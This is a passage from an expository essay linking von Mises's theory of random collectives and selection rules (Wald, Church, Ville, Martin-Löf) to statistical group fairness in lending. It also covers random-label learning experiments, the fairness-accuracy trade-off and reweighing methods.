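Kamke and von Mises also disagreed about what the axiom means. A gambler could follow Kamke's rule by luck, betting on all the winning tosses and no others. But von Mises's axiom describes what actually happens, and no gambler has ever been that lucky for long. *Roots of Randomness* compares Kamke's rule to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that reduces disorder by sorting molecules. Physicists can imagine the demon without giving up the law that disorder increases.

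On this reading, whether a selection is admissible depends on how someone chose the positions as well as on which positions they chose. The list "2, 3, 7, 10" is harmless if a gambler wrote it down before the tosses, but cheating if the gambler copied it from the results. Van Lambalgen calls such a property *intensional*, and one cannot recognise it from the list alone.

Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises’ Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, also doubts that Kamke's rule ignores the outcomes. But she does not think this settles the matter, because this defence of von Mises relies on his unusual views about which mathematical objects exist, and he still had to show that collectives exist. He also never defined admissibility precisely. Erhard Tornier, another early critic, thought admissibility made perfect sense in practice but that no purely mathematical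 definition could capture it.

### The same test for groups

Von Mises's reply to Kamke seems to carry over to fairness, although he did not write about fairness and Derr and Williamson do not apply the reply to it. A complaint about unequal rates needs a group that one can identify without looking at the outcome in question, such as women or the customers of one branch. Nobody complains that people who repaid have a repayment rate of 100%, since that is true by definition.

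Suppose the 500 borrowers who repaid were exactly the 500 young ones. "The young" and "those who repaid" would then be the same people, but only the repayment gap between young and old would call for an explanation. Derr and Williamson cannot express this difference, because they represent a group as a sequence of 0s and 1s that records only who belongs to it. When they require fairness to every group represented this way, they include the one whose sequence matches the repayment labels.

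Whether a group counts also depends on which data one is judging. "Those who repaid" is a good group for judging predictions the bank made before anyone had paid. If the bank wrongly expected most of them to default, they have a complaint, and Separation is based on this kind of comparison. A less clear case is "people whose debts went to a collection agency", which does not mention repayment, although the agency chose them because they had not paid.

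Excluding groups defined by the outcome is not enough to save premise 2, however, because if every group of 400 applicants has the same rate, every applicant must have the same label. A lottery could have picked any of these groups, so each passes von Mises's test on its own. The problem comes from requiring equal rates in all of them at once, so the family of groups must also be limited.

Von Mises later took a similar view of selection rules. He said that a given problem never involves "all" selections, only a few, and that one assumes those few leave the frequency unchanged. *Roots of Randomness* objects that this can't be the whole truth about a real coin. The tosses would have been the same if a mathematician had chosen a different calculation, so the selections needed for that calculation should leave the frequency unchanged too. This objection has less force for fairness, because a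 lender may owe equal treatment to women without owing equal repayment rates to every group that someone might have asked about.

### What a countable list allows

With a shorter list of rules, data can vary and still pass. In 1937 Wald proved that for any countable list of selection rules and any frequency p, there are collectives with that frequency, as many of them as there are real numbers. (A list is countable if one can number its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends.)

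Bienvenu and Shen explain that this now looks almost trivial. Suppose we generate the sequence by tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability p. The tosses that any one rule selects behave like a new series of tosses of the same coin, so the frequency of 1s among them approaches p with probability 1. Each rule therefore excludes a set of sequences with probability zero.

The union of countably many such sets still has probability zero. For any ε > 0, one can cover the first set with a set of probability at most ε/2, the second with one of probability at most ε/4, and so on, so the total is at most ε. Almost every sequence the coin could produce therefore passes the whole list.

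The proof fails for the set of *all* rules because that set is uncountable. Each rule still excludes only a set of sequences with probability zero, but together these sets contain every sequence that keeps producing both 0s and 1s.

Wald's own proof was more constructive, and the bank's two sensitive attributes are enough to show the idea. They divide the applicants into four cells: young members of A, old members of A, young members of B and old members of B. In each cell, give the first applicant a 1, the second a 0, and keep alternating:

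| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | B |
| Age | Young | Young | Old | Young | Old | Young | Old | Old |
| Label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rate in each cell approaches 50%. Since A, B, the young and the old each consist of two cells, their rates approach 50% too. With n rules there are up to 2ⁿ cells. For an endless list of rules, we add them one at a time, each time waiting until the sequence is so long that the new cells can't disturb the frequency.

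Wald considered countability a mild restriction. As Zaffora Blando reports, he reasoned that a rule has to follow from a mathematical law, and that a formal language has only countably many formulas for stating such laws. Similarly, a regulator can protect only groups it can describe. "Those who repaid" also describes a group, but that group has no definite members until the outcomes are known, and Wald's proof needs rules that someone could fix in advance.

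A long list of groups is not necessarily a strict one. *Place Selections Revisited*, a later chapter of van Lambalgen's thesis, cites a theorem by Hugo Steinhaus about subsequences picked by tossing a coin for each term. If a sequence has a limiting frequency, almost every subsequence picked this way has the same one, whatever the coin's bias. So even the sequence 101010… is fair to almost every group that a lottery could produce. But it is unfair to the odd-numbered applicants, and a list containing only that group would be enough to reveal this.

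### Computable rules

A sequence can pass every rule on a countable list even though nobody would call it random. Karl Popper and others considered rules that select every outcome following a fixed pattern, such as every toss after 001. Writing out every finite string of 0s and 1s in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on) and running them together gives a sequence that passes all of these rules. *Roots of Randomness* credits this sequence, which begins 0100011011000, to David Champernowne. The frequency of 1s is one half after every pattern, but anyone who knows how the sequence is built can continue it forever.

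Church thought the choice of a formal language was arbitrary, so he wanted a list that didn't depend on one. In 1940 he proposed allowing every rule that an algorithm can carry out. He argued that a roulette player can't use a system that exists only as a mathematical function, because the player must be able to calculate whether to bet. There are only countably many algorithms, so Wald's theorem applies. Champernowne's sequence is not random by this definition, because a program that can generate a sequence can also select its 1s.

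Van Lambalgen thinks Church excludes too many selections by admitting only computable rules. A gambler can toss a second coin to decide when to bet on the first, and this selection should be admissible even though no algorithm predicts the second coin. In his view, a selection is admissible if the process behind it is physically independent of the one that produces the outcomes. Computable rules are independent of coin tosses, as far as anyone knows, but so are many other ways of selecting. This criticism matters for fairness because sex and ethnicity are facts about people, not values computed from an applicant's position on a list.

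### Ville's objection and Martin-Löf's definition

In the table of eight applicants, the share of 1s starts at 100%, falls to 75% after the fourth applicant and reaches 50% after the eighth. It can never drop below 50%, because each cell always has as many 1s as 0s, or one more. In the sequences that Ville constructed in 1939, which pass every rule on a countable list, the share of 1s also stays on one side of its limit. Bienvenu and Shen point out that Wald's construction already produces such a sequence as a by-product, although Ville does not mention this.

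In real coin tosses, by contrast, the share of heads keeps swinging above and below one half with probability 1, by the law of the iterated logarithm. A gambler can exploit a sequence that stays on one side. Suppose a sequence passes all of Church's rules and its 1s never fall behind its 0s. The lead of the 1s must then grow without limit, because if it kept returning to some lowest level, a computable rule could wait for that level and select only 1s. A gambler who starts with a dollar and bets a dollar on 1 every time will therefore never go into debt, and their money will grow without limit.

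Church's rules miss this because the winnings grow more slowly than the number of bets. The average gain per bet shrinks to zero, and a change in frequency would show up only as a lasting gain per bet. Ville proposed to look at the gambler's capital instead. Let m(x) be the capital after the outcomes x, and let x0 and x1 be the same outcomes followed by a 0 or a 1. At even odds, a fair game requires

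m(x) = ½ · (m(x0) + m(x1))

Ville called a function with this property a *martingale*. The gambler can vary the stakes but can't bet more than they have. A sequence is random in Ville's sense if no martingale on a chosen countable list earns unlimited capital from it.

This leaves open which martingales belong on the list. As with selection rules, if a random sequence had to obey every law that holds with probability 1, there would be no random sequences. For any given sequence, "the coin will not produce exactly this sequence" is such a law, and the sequence itself breaks it. *A New Start*, another chapter of van Lambalgen's thesis, concludes that one has to choose among the laws.

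In 1966 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed that a random sequence must obey every law of probability whose exceptions an algorithm can expose. Each of his tests has infinitely many levels. At level n, an algorithm lists suspicious beginnings, and the sequences that start with one of them have a total probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. In a simple test, the only suspicious beginning at level n is a run of n 1s. A sequence fails a test if it has a suspicious beginning at every level, as an endless run of 1s does here. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it fails no test.

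There are only countably many of these tests, so a series of coin tosses passes them all with probability 1. One universal test rejects every sequence that fails any of the others. Martin-Löf's definition excludes Ville's one-sided sequences. Derr and Williamson note that every Martin-Löf random sequence passes all computable selection rules, though the converse is false.

*An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (Tadaki, 2016) holds that Martin-Löf's notion of randomness is precisely the collective that von Mises wanted to define. *A New Start*, however, finds that the two ideas have little in common except the name. Von Mises started with a sequence and derived the probability from it, while Martin-Löf needs the probability first to decide whether a sequence is random. A fairness audit is closer to von Mises's approach because it compares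 a group's rate with the overall rate in the same data.

Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but did not see it as an objection. He used infinite sequences only to calculate what happens in finite ones, and for that he needed stable frequencies. Zaffora Blando agrees that the theorem is less damaging than its reputation suggests. In her view, it shows that von Mises failed to capture unpredictability, which is a smaller failure than having no workable theory of probability.

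Even Martin-Löf's definition permits a good deal of unfairness. *Roots of Randomness* describes a dishonest casino that uses a new coin every day. On day n, the coin favours the house with probability

½ · (1 + 1/(n + 1))

The house's chance of winning falls from 75% on the first day to 55% on the ninth. An inspector who tosses each day's coin once gets a sequence that looks Martin-Löf random, although the house has an advantage every day. If the advantage shrank more slowly, the sequence could still pass Church's rules but would probably fail Martin-Löf's tests. A bank could also favour one group by a margin that shrinks every year, and if the margin shrank fast enough, neither definition would reveal it.

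### Why a universal list does not settle fairness

Derr and Williamson point out that accepting Martin-Löf's definition as the one true account of randomness also determines which groups count. A Martin-Löf random sequence is fair to every group that a program can pick out, so only the remaining groups can suffer discrimination. Derr and Williamson reject this way of choosing groups because the moral meaning of computable groups is unclear, and because nobody has shown that groups defined by gender are computable.

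The doubt about gender deserves more weight. Every group in a finite population is computable, because a program can contain a list of the group's members. Restricting fairness to computable groups therefore excludes no group, so the labels must still be constant.

In an infinite population, counting only computable groups can leave out the groups that matter. In the earlier example of i.i.d. data, chance assigned applicants to A or B, and the labels behaved like tosses of a fair coin although 60% of A and 43% of B repaid. With probability 1, such labels are Martin-Löf random and therefore fair to every computable group. But chance decided who belongs to A, so no program can list its members, and A is not counted. The prime-numbered applicants are counted, but their repayment rate is the same as the whole population's.

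The list of groups could be enlarged by letting programs read the applicants' files. If the files record sex, women would then be a computable group. But so would high earners, and someone would still have to decide which groups are entitled to equal rates.

### Whether probability needs a list

Derr and Williamson write that however one defines randomness, "it is an ethical choice". This would matter less to statistics if probability could do without von Mises's second condition, randomness. *A unified interpretation of probability* argues that it can, based on a proof by the philosopher Donald Gillies that stable frequencies alone imply Kolmogorov's axioms.

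The paper proposes a careful description of the experiment instead of a list of rules. For a die, this includes the die, the hand that throws it and the table it lands on. Glue on the table could change the probabilities, so throws with and without glue are different experiments. For loans, this approach could treat applicants from A and B as two series with stable frequencies of 60% and 43%. Both numbers would be legitimate probabilities, and defining them would not require a list of protected groups.

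*Roots of Randomness* defends the opposite view, that anyone who interprets probabilities as frequencies has to believe in collectives. The frequency of 1s in the sequence 101010… is stable at one half, so the usual rule for two tosses of a fair coin predicts two 1s in a quarter of all pairs. But if we divide the sequence into pairs, every pair is 10, never 11. We can multiply the probabilities only if we assume that the second toss in a pair has the same frequency of 1s after a 1 as it has overall, which is invariance under a selection rule.

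The two views conflict less than they seem to. Kolmogorov's axioms don't require successive tosses to be independent, so Gillies can derive the axioms without selection rules. Multiplying probabilities requires an extra assumption, but only about the selections used in the calculation. In the newer paper, frequency stabilisation is also the only criterion of randomness "besides unpredictability". That qualification brings back the need to choose because, as Derr and Williamson point out, unpredictability is always relative to a set of prediction methods.

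People can therefore define and use probabilities without first settling which groups deserve protection. Derr and Williamson's slogan is too broad, because a rule that selects the prime-numbered tosses of a coin raises no ethical question. Its more modest version still holds. When the data are about people and the rules stand for groups, choosing the rules means choosing which groups the data must be fair to.

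### Choosing the groups

Derr and Williamson reject any universal definition of randomness, partly because of what it would imply about fairness. If mathematics supplied the one correct definition of randomness, it would also supply the one correct statistical standard of fairness. Yet people have argued about sexism and racism for a long time without discovering a single correct standard.

That inference is weak, because one can use Martin-Löf's definition for coins and a different list for loans. Zaffora Blando also defends a plurality of definitions of randomness, but she does so by examining the mathematical arguments for three rival definitions and finding each inadequate on its own. The case for treating the list of groups as an ethical choice doesn't need a theory of randomness. Two groups can have the same size and repayment rate when only one has a history of exclusion from credit,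 and the 0s and 1s don't show which one.

The choice of groups also lacks a check that von Mises had. A physicist who wrongly assumes that a selection leaves a frequency unchanged will get wrong predictions and can correct the assumption. When a regulator leaves a group off the list, no prediction fails, so someone has to notice the omission and argue that it is wrong.

Derr and Williamson follow von Mises in wanting people to choose the list of groups before they look at the data, because it is easy to find rules that any given sequence passes. Suppose the repayment rates are 60% in group A and 43% in group B, but 50% among both young and old borrowers. A bank that saw these figures first could decide that only age matters and declare its records fair.

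Taken strictly, though, this advice would also exclude people whose disadvantage is first discovered in the data. Von Mises's idea of admissibility suggests a more flexible rule. If the records show a low repayment rate in a district that nobody had thought about, the bank can still identify the district's residents without knowing who repaid. It can add the district to its list now and use next year's loans to check whether the gap was more than chance.

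## Why totally random data cannot support prediction

Each group on the list rules out one difference that a bank might have used to predict repayment. If the list contains every group, no differences are left, and Derr and Williamson call such data "statistically useless". Their definition makes the data useless for prediction in a quite different way from the one the word "random" suggests.

### Constant labels and coin flips

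Suppose all thousand applicants repaid. These labels are fair to every group, and a model that predicts repayment for everyone is always right. The applicants' files can't improve its predictions because every applicant has the same outcome.

Now suppose the bank tossed a fair coin for each applicant and recorded heads as 1. These labels vary, so there is something to predict, but income, age and everything else in the files don't help predict them. Any model will be right about half the time on new applicants.

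The coin flips are unfair to the people who got heads, so they fail Derr and Williamson's test, even though most people would call them totally random. The bank can't exploit this unfairness because it doesn't know who those people are until the coins have landed. Prediction depends on whether the labels are fair to the groups the bank can pick out from an applicant's features.

Constant labels can still serve some statistical purposes. If the thousand applicants are a random sample from a larger population, the absence of defaults among them is good evidence that defaults are rare in that population. If the true default rate were above 0.3%, a sample with no defaults would occur less than 5% of the time. The bank could use this evidence to set a low interest rate, but not to judge one borrower a better risk than another. Premise 4 is therefore plausible only if "useless" means useless for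 telling people apart.

The labels are only one column of the bank's data. If the other columns also had to be fair to every group, they would have to be constant too, and everyone would be recorded as the same sex. The dataset would be one row copied a thousand times, and nobody could use it to compare men with women.

### Why the features stop helping

The case of the coin flips has a short proof. Let p be the base rate and X a person's features. A group is definable from the features if it consists of everyone whose features fall in some set B, such as "under 30 with an income above 40,000". Suppose the labels are independent of every group of this kind:

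P(Y = 1 and X in B) = p · P(X in B), for every B

This is what it means for the label to be independent of the features. If B contains a single combination of features x, dividing both sides by the share of people who have it gives

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = p

So whatever the bank finds in an applicant's file, its estimate of the chance of repayment should stay at p.

No model can get around this. A model that uses the features to predict 1 or 0 splits the applicants in two, and the people for whom it predicts 1 are themselves a group definable from the features. Let q be their share of all applicants. By assumption, a share p of them repay, and so does a share p of the rest. The model is therefore right about

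p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q)

of the applicants. This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, and the bank reaches that maximum by making the same prediction for everyone. At a base rate of 50%, every model is right half the time. At 90%, predicting repayment for everyone is right 90% of the time, and any model that varies its predictions does worse.

The result also holds for scores. If a model gives each applicant a score r(X) between 0 and 1, its average squared error is

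p · (1 − p) + the average of (r(X) − p)²

The second part is zero only if everyone's score is p.

The proof requires the labels to be fair to *every* group definable from the features. Suppose the bank records only group and age, and that 150 of 200 young members of A repaid, along with 50 of 200 old members of A, 100 of 300 young members of B and 200 of 300 old members of B. The labels are fair to A, B, the young and the old, since half of each repaid. But of the 500 people who are either young members of A or old members of B, 350 repaid, while only 150 of the other 500 did. A model that predicts repayment for exactly the first 500 is right about 700 of the 1,000 applicants.

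| Labels | Uncertainty about one label | Information from group and age | Best rate of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| Fair coin flips | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| Fair only to A, B, the young and the old | 1 bit | 0.12 bits | 70% |

One bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. The row for coin flips ignores chance differences between the groups. In the last row, neither group nor age gives any information about repayment on its own, so all 0.12 bits come from the combination of the two.

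Features can be informative without increasing the number of correct predictions. If 80% of the young and 60% of the old repaid, the best guess would be that a person repays, whatever their age. Age would still help a lender set interest rates.

### Networks that memorise random labels

The best-known experiments on random labels had nothing to do with fairness. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, wanted to know why large neural networks do well on images they have never processed before. They took CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced the labels with random ones. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. With the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, the networks got these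 shares of images right:

| Network and data | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% | 10% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% | 10% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

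The test results for random labels match the proof's prediction. The network also gets every training image right, which is consistent with the proof because the connection it found between images and labels holds only among those 50,000 images. The proof is about the population that new cases come from, where no such connection exists. Because the training images differ from one another, their pixels are enough to identify each one, so the group labelled "cat" can be defined from the pixels even though the labels were assigned at random.

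A bank could make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels for n cases with d features. For a thousand applicants with ten features each, no two applicants identical, 2,010 weights are enough. The bank therefore could not judge from a network's perfect fit to past loans whether its data were useful for prediction.

Data can also be partly useless. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each CIFAR10 label a fixed chance of being replaced with a random class. As they raised that chance, the test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error of guessing. At intermediate noise levels, the networks learned from the correct labels and memorised the wrong ones.

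*A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning* (2019) gives a small example with twelve simple shapes, eight for training and four for testing, all randomly labeled. The training labels happen to match whether a shape is filled in, so a network can learn that rule, but the rule fails on half of the test shapes.

These experiments are now ten years old, and nobody needs new ones to show that random labels are useless for prediction. Researchers still argue about why the same networks do well on true labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the difficulty in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Classical learning theory guarantees that results on training data will carry over to new data if the method chooses from a limited enough set of models. A method that can fit random labels does not meet this condition, so the guarantee cannot explain the networks' success on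 true labels. Many researchers now think that training favours simple models among all those that fit the training data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new data.

With random labels, preferring one model over another could not improve prediction. A model that fits noisy training data perfectly still can't have a lower error on new data than the best possible model. For fair coin flips, the best possible model has an error of 50%, however many flips the training data contain.

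Data with random labels can still be useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on CIFAR10 images with random labels, then on fresh images with real or random labels. Depending on the settings, the first round of training made the second easier or harder. It could help because the images still had their ordinary structure, and a network can learn about that structure regardless of the labels.

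### Where randomness is useful

A statistician might find premise 4 absurd, since some of the most valuable data in science are random on purpose. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a text message before the due date makes people more likely to repay. If loan officers chose whom to remind, they might pick the most reliable customers. So the bank chooses 500 of the thousand borrowers by lot and reminds only them. Of those reminded, 275 repay, compared with 225 of the rest. The draw didn't depend on income, age or any other trait, recorded or not, so the two groups should differ in these only by chance. The gap of 10 percentage points is therefore good evidence that reminders work.

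The random column here is a feature, the reminder. The label is statistically related to it, or the trial would have found no effect. Under premise 1, the reminders are fair, apart from chance differences, to any group whose membership was settled before the draw. They are unfair to the borrowers who repaid, because 55% of them received a reminder, compared with 50% of all borrowers. The trial was designed to detect this unfairness. A reminder column that was fair to every group would be constant, so either everyone or nobody would get a reminder, and the bank would have nothing to compare.

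Social scientists use the same design to look for discrimination. In an audit study of hiring, they send employers fictitious applications and choose at random whether the name suggests, say, a man or a woman. The random column is the sensitive attribute. *The Illusion of Fairness* (2025) uses data from audit studies to estimate the probability that discrimination affected each label, and corrects the labels. It finds that the usual way of testing models can make them look fairer than they are.

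Randomness is also useful as a baseline. To check whether its 10-point gap was luck, the bank can shuffle the reminder column in its data, reassigning the 500 reminders to borrowers at random, and recalculate the gap. If it repeats this many times, only about 2 in every 1,000 shuffles will produce a gap of at least 10 points in either direction. Statisticians call this a permutation test. Shuffling the labels instead would work just as well.

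Each shuffled dataset contains no information about whether reminders work, so it makes a good baseline. It indicates how large a gap can appear by chance. Zhang and colleagues describe their experiment as a variant of this test. Their networks scored 100% on random labels in training, so their 100% on the true labels was no evidence that they had learned anything general. But a baseline is useful only when compared with the original data. If the bank had only one shuffled copy of its records, it could not find out whether the reminders had worked.

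Premise 4 therefore holds only in a narrower form. When a label is independent of everything on record, the records cannot support predictions that distinguish one person from another. But "statistically useless" is too strong a description of such data, because it can still reveal the base rate or show that a treatment made no difference, which is worth knowing if the treatment costs money.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

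Derr and Williamson also apply the idea of randomness to predictions. People can rarely choose how fair their data are, so they ask for fair predictions instead. In Derr and Williamson's view, the methods for making predictions fair introduce randomness after the fact, which makes fair predictors "randomizers". An accurate model uses every connection between the features and the label, including those that run through sensitive attributes. A fair model deliberately ignores some of these connections, so its accuracy usually falls.

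This is certainly true at the extreme, where predictions satisfy Independence for every group. Those predictions must be the same for everyone, so in the loan example they are right about only 500 of the thousand applicants. But "randomizer" is misleading when the list of groups is short. The model that was right about 700 applicants predicts repayment for exactly half of A and half of B, and it doesn't choose them at random.

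Derr and Williamson cite only one source for the loss of accuracy, a 2019 paper by Wick, Panda and Tristan called *Unlocking Fairness*. *Unlocking Fairness* reports that most researchers believe in such a loss, but concludes that it can disappear when researchers stop measuring accuracy against biased labels.

To illustrate, take again the loan records that wrongly list as defaulters 60 of the 300 people in B who repaid. One model reproduces the true labels and another reproduces the records:

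| Model | Predicts repayment in A | Predicts repayment in B | Correct according to the records | Correct in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the true labels | 50% | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| Reproduces the records | 50% | 40% | 100% | 94% |

A bank that trusts its records will think that equal treatment costs 6 points of accuracy, when it actually gains 6.

Wick and colleagues tested this idea on data with both true and biased labels. In one set of experiments, they simulated all the data and controlled how often bias corrupted a label. The true labels and the features were independent of the protected attribute, but the biased labels were not. In another set, they treated the COMPAS records of reoffending as correct and added bias to them. Because base rates differ between groups in COMPAS, they ran these experiments on both the original data and a version with records dropped to make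 the rates equal.

They compared three fair classifiers with an ordinary one, with random guessing, and with an ideal one that learned from the true labels. Two of the fair classifiers enforced equal rates on the training data, one through weights and the other through a penalty. The third, which was new, applied the penalty to people without labels:

(average predicted probability in the protected group − average in the other group)²

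They measured fairness as the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, where 1 means the rates are equal. They measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. They averaged the results over ten simulated datasets or, for COMPAS, ten ways of splitting the data.

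On the COMPAS data with equal rates and the bias set to 0.25, fairer models scored lower on the biased labels and higher on the true ones. The effects were not large. On the poster by Wick and colleagues, the scale for these scores runs from about 0.59 to 0.65 for the biased labels and from about 0.58 to 0.64 for the true ones. When they increased the bias, the fair classifiers' advantage on the true labels grew.

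The result depended on the groups really being equal. On the unaltered COMPAS data, fairness at first lowered the scores, even when Wick and colleagues used the labels they had declared correct. It helped only after they added enough label bias.

In a further experiment, they held label bias at 20% and made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to that group. The two fair classifiers that relied on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Only the classifier that used data on unlabelled people kept the ratio close to 1. However, those people came from a population without this kind of bias, and a bank may not have access to such a population.

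Wick and colleagues admit that their argument can seem circular, because they assume that the truth is fair, look only at fair models, and then find that fairness improves accuracy. They answer that the assumption does not guarantee the result, since a model that guesses at random is also fair.

The NeurIPS 2019 conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers were dissatisfied with its execution. One reviewer suspected that the paper was attacking a straw man. The reviewer wrote that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly fair if the labels are correct and fair, and that many researchers already know that the conflict between accuracy and fairness comes from biased labels. After the authors responded, the reviewer conceded that the confusion might be more common than they had thought.

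Newer work reaches the same conclusion with more realistic data. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, started from real records of students on a Portuguese course and on two online courses, where men and women passed at similar rates. They balanced one dataset exactly by removing 117 girls who had passed, which left 266 girls and 266 boys with the same number of passes. They treated these records as the truth and then added bias, for example by lowering the scores of one sex before deciding who had passed. When they tested models on the original records, they found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy with three learning algorithms and eight methods for reducing bias.

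Legast and colleagues also found that biased selection of people, unlike wrong labels, distorts even measurements of Independence. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, also from 2026, proposes a way to correct for label errors that differ between groups using only the biased data. In tests on partly synthetic data, the corrected models were fairer and more accurate than unconstrained ones when judged by the unbiased labels.

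As in the earlier experiments on label bias, the researchers decided which labels to treat as true. Their results show that the loss can disappear, but not how often it does outside experiments. Where the true rates differ between groups, Independence still causes the loss that Yeom and Tschantz calculated.

Enforcing fairness can reduce accuracy even when the labels are correct and have equal rates across groups. In the loan example, the labels are correct and fair to A, B, the young and the old, and the best model gets 700 applicants right. But it predicts repayment for 40% of the young and 60% of the old, so it violates Independence for age. The repair that loses the fewest correct predictions changes the prediction to 0 for 50 old members of B and to 1 for 50 young members of B. The model then predicts repayment for half of every listed group, but it gets only about 667 applicants right.

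A perfect model would have avoided this loss, but group and age don't determine who repays. Wick and colleagues avoid it in their simulations by making the features and the true label *jointly* independent of the protected attribute. In the loan example, repayment alone is independent of age, but repayment and group membership together are not, because members of A who repaid make up 30% of the young and 10% of the old. Derr and Williamson's word also fits this case literally, because the bank has to choose by lot which 50 people in each cell get a different prediction. Nothing on record distinguishes people in the same cell.

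## Making data fair to a chosen list of groups

A bank that cares about two groups needs equal repayment rates only in those two groups. It can get equal rates from records with unequal ones without changing any labels, and the records stay useful for prediction.

### Reweighing

Suppose a second bank has 1,000 records, in which 100 of the 400 people in group A and 300 of the 600 people in group B have a label of 1. The rates are 25% and 50%, and the overall rate is 40%. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record a weight that depends on its group s and its label y:

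W(s, y) = P(s) · P(y) / P(s, y)

Each person's weight is the share of people who would have that person's group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share who actually have them. For members of A with label 1, the weight is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1, or 1.6.

| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, label 1 | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| A, label 0 | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
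| B, label 1 | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| B, label 0 | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |

The weighted rate is 40% in both groups (160 out of 400 in A and 240 out of 600 in B). The group sizes and the overall rate have not changed.

Differences within each group remain after weighting. Suppose 200 of the 400 people in A have high incomes, and 80 of them have a 1, compared with 20 of the 200 with low incomes. Weighting raises these rates from 40% and 10% to 57% and 18%, so income is still informative. The weighted data are fair to A and B but far from constant, and a lender could learn from them. Derr and Williamson's argument does not apply to data like these.

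Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive repair called massaging. It would change 60 labels in A from 0 to 1 and 60 in B from 1 to 0, starting with the people whom a preliminary model places closest to the borderline. A third method draws a new sample in which each combination of group and label has its weighted size. Reweighing is easy to apply, and the fairness software toolkit AIF360 includes it as a ready-made function.

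Equal rates in the training data don't guarantee equal rates in the predictions, as the loan example showed. Kamiran and Calders therefore repaired only the training data and tested their models on unaltered records. In the Adult data, the share of people with a high income was 19.45 percentage points larger among men than among women. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of simple questions, produced a gap of 16.48 points in its predictions. Leaving sex out of the data didn't narrow the gap, which was then 16.65 points. When they resampled the training data, giving priority to borderline cases, the gap fell to 3.32 points and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Reweighing also kept accuracy high, but massaging and this kind of resampling balanced accuracy and equal rates better.

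Whether such methods correct the data depends on why the rates differed. In one of Kamiran and Calders's examples, several researchers survey hospital patients in different regions, and the one who covers Eindhoven records anxiety more readily than the others. Equalising the rates across regions assumes that the difference comes from the researchers, not the patients. If patients in Eindhoven really are more anxious, the weights hide a real difference between regions.

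### Two fair attributes and four unequal cells

The first bank's thousand loans seem to need no weights, because each attribute on its own shows equal rates. The combinations of group and age look very different:

| Cell | Applicants | Repaid | Rate | Weight of a 1 | Weight of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, A | 200 | 150 | 75% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Old, A | 200 | 50 | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Young, B | 300 | 100 | 33% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
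| Old, B | 300 | 200 | 67% | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A bank that lists only four groups (A, B, the young and the old) will call these records fair, even though old members of A are a third as likely to have a 1 as young members of A.

The last two columns contain the weights that the bank would get by treating each cell as a group. They bring the rate to 50% in every cell, and therefore in all 15 groups made up of whole cells. If the bank has recorded only group and age, the reweighted data can no longer support any prediction, because the list now covers every group the bank could pick out. If it has also recorded income, differences between high and low earners within a cell can remain, so the data can still be useful.

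Predictions can have the same pattern. Kearns and colleagues imagine a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. In a population where race and sex are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and note that it can happen by accident. Derr and Williamson mention the same danger when they write that custom categories can provide "fairness by group-design".

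The obvious remedy is to add combinations of attributes to the list. Kearns and colleagues report that Facebook did this in its hate speech rules in 2017. The rules protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes, so black women counted as their own group, in addition to black people and women.

### Searching for the worst group

Checking every group on a long list can take too much time, so Kearns and colleagues audit a model by trying to predict its decisions from people's protected attributes alone. Suppose the model accepts half of all people. If a rule predicts its decisions better than a coin toss, the model accepts an unusual share of the people the rule picks out, or of those it leaves out.

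One can audit labels in the same way. The rule "young member of A or old member of B", which was right about 700 of the thousand applicants, defines a group whose repayment rate is 20 percentage points above the overall rate. On Kearns and colleagues' measure, the gap times the group's share of the population, this group scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each single combination of group and age scores only 0.05, so the combined group is a worse case.

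When the base rate is one half, any rule that is right with probability ½ + γ gives a group with a score of at least γ/2. Conversely, any group with a score of γ gives a rule that is right with probability at least ½ + γ. Labels are therefore fair to every group on such a list exactly when no group on the list helps to predict them by itself.

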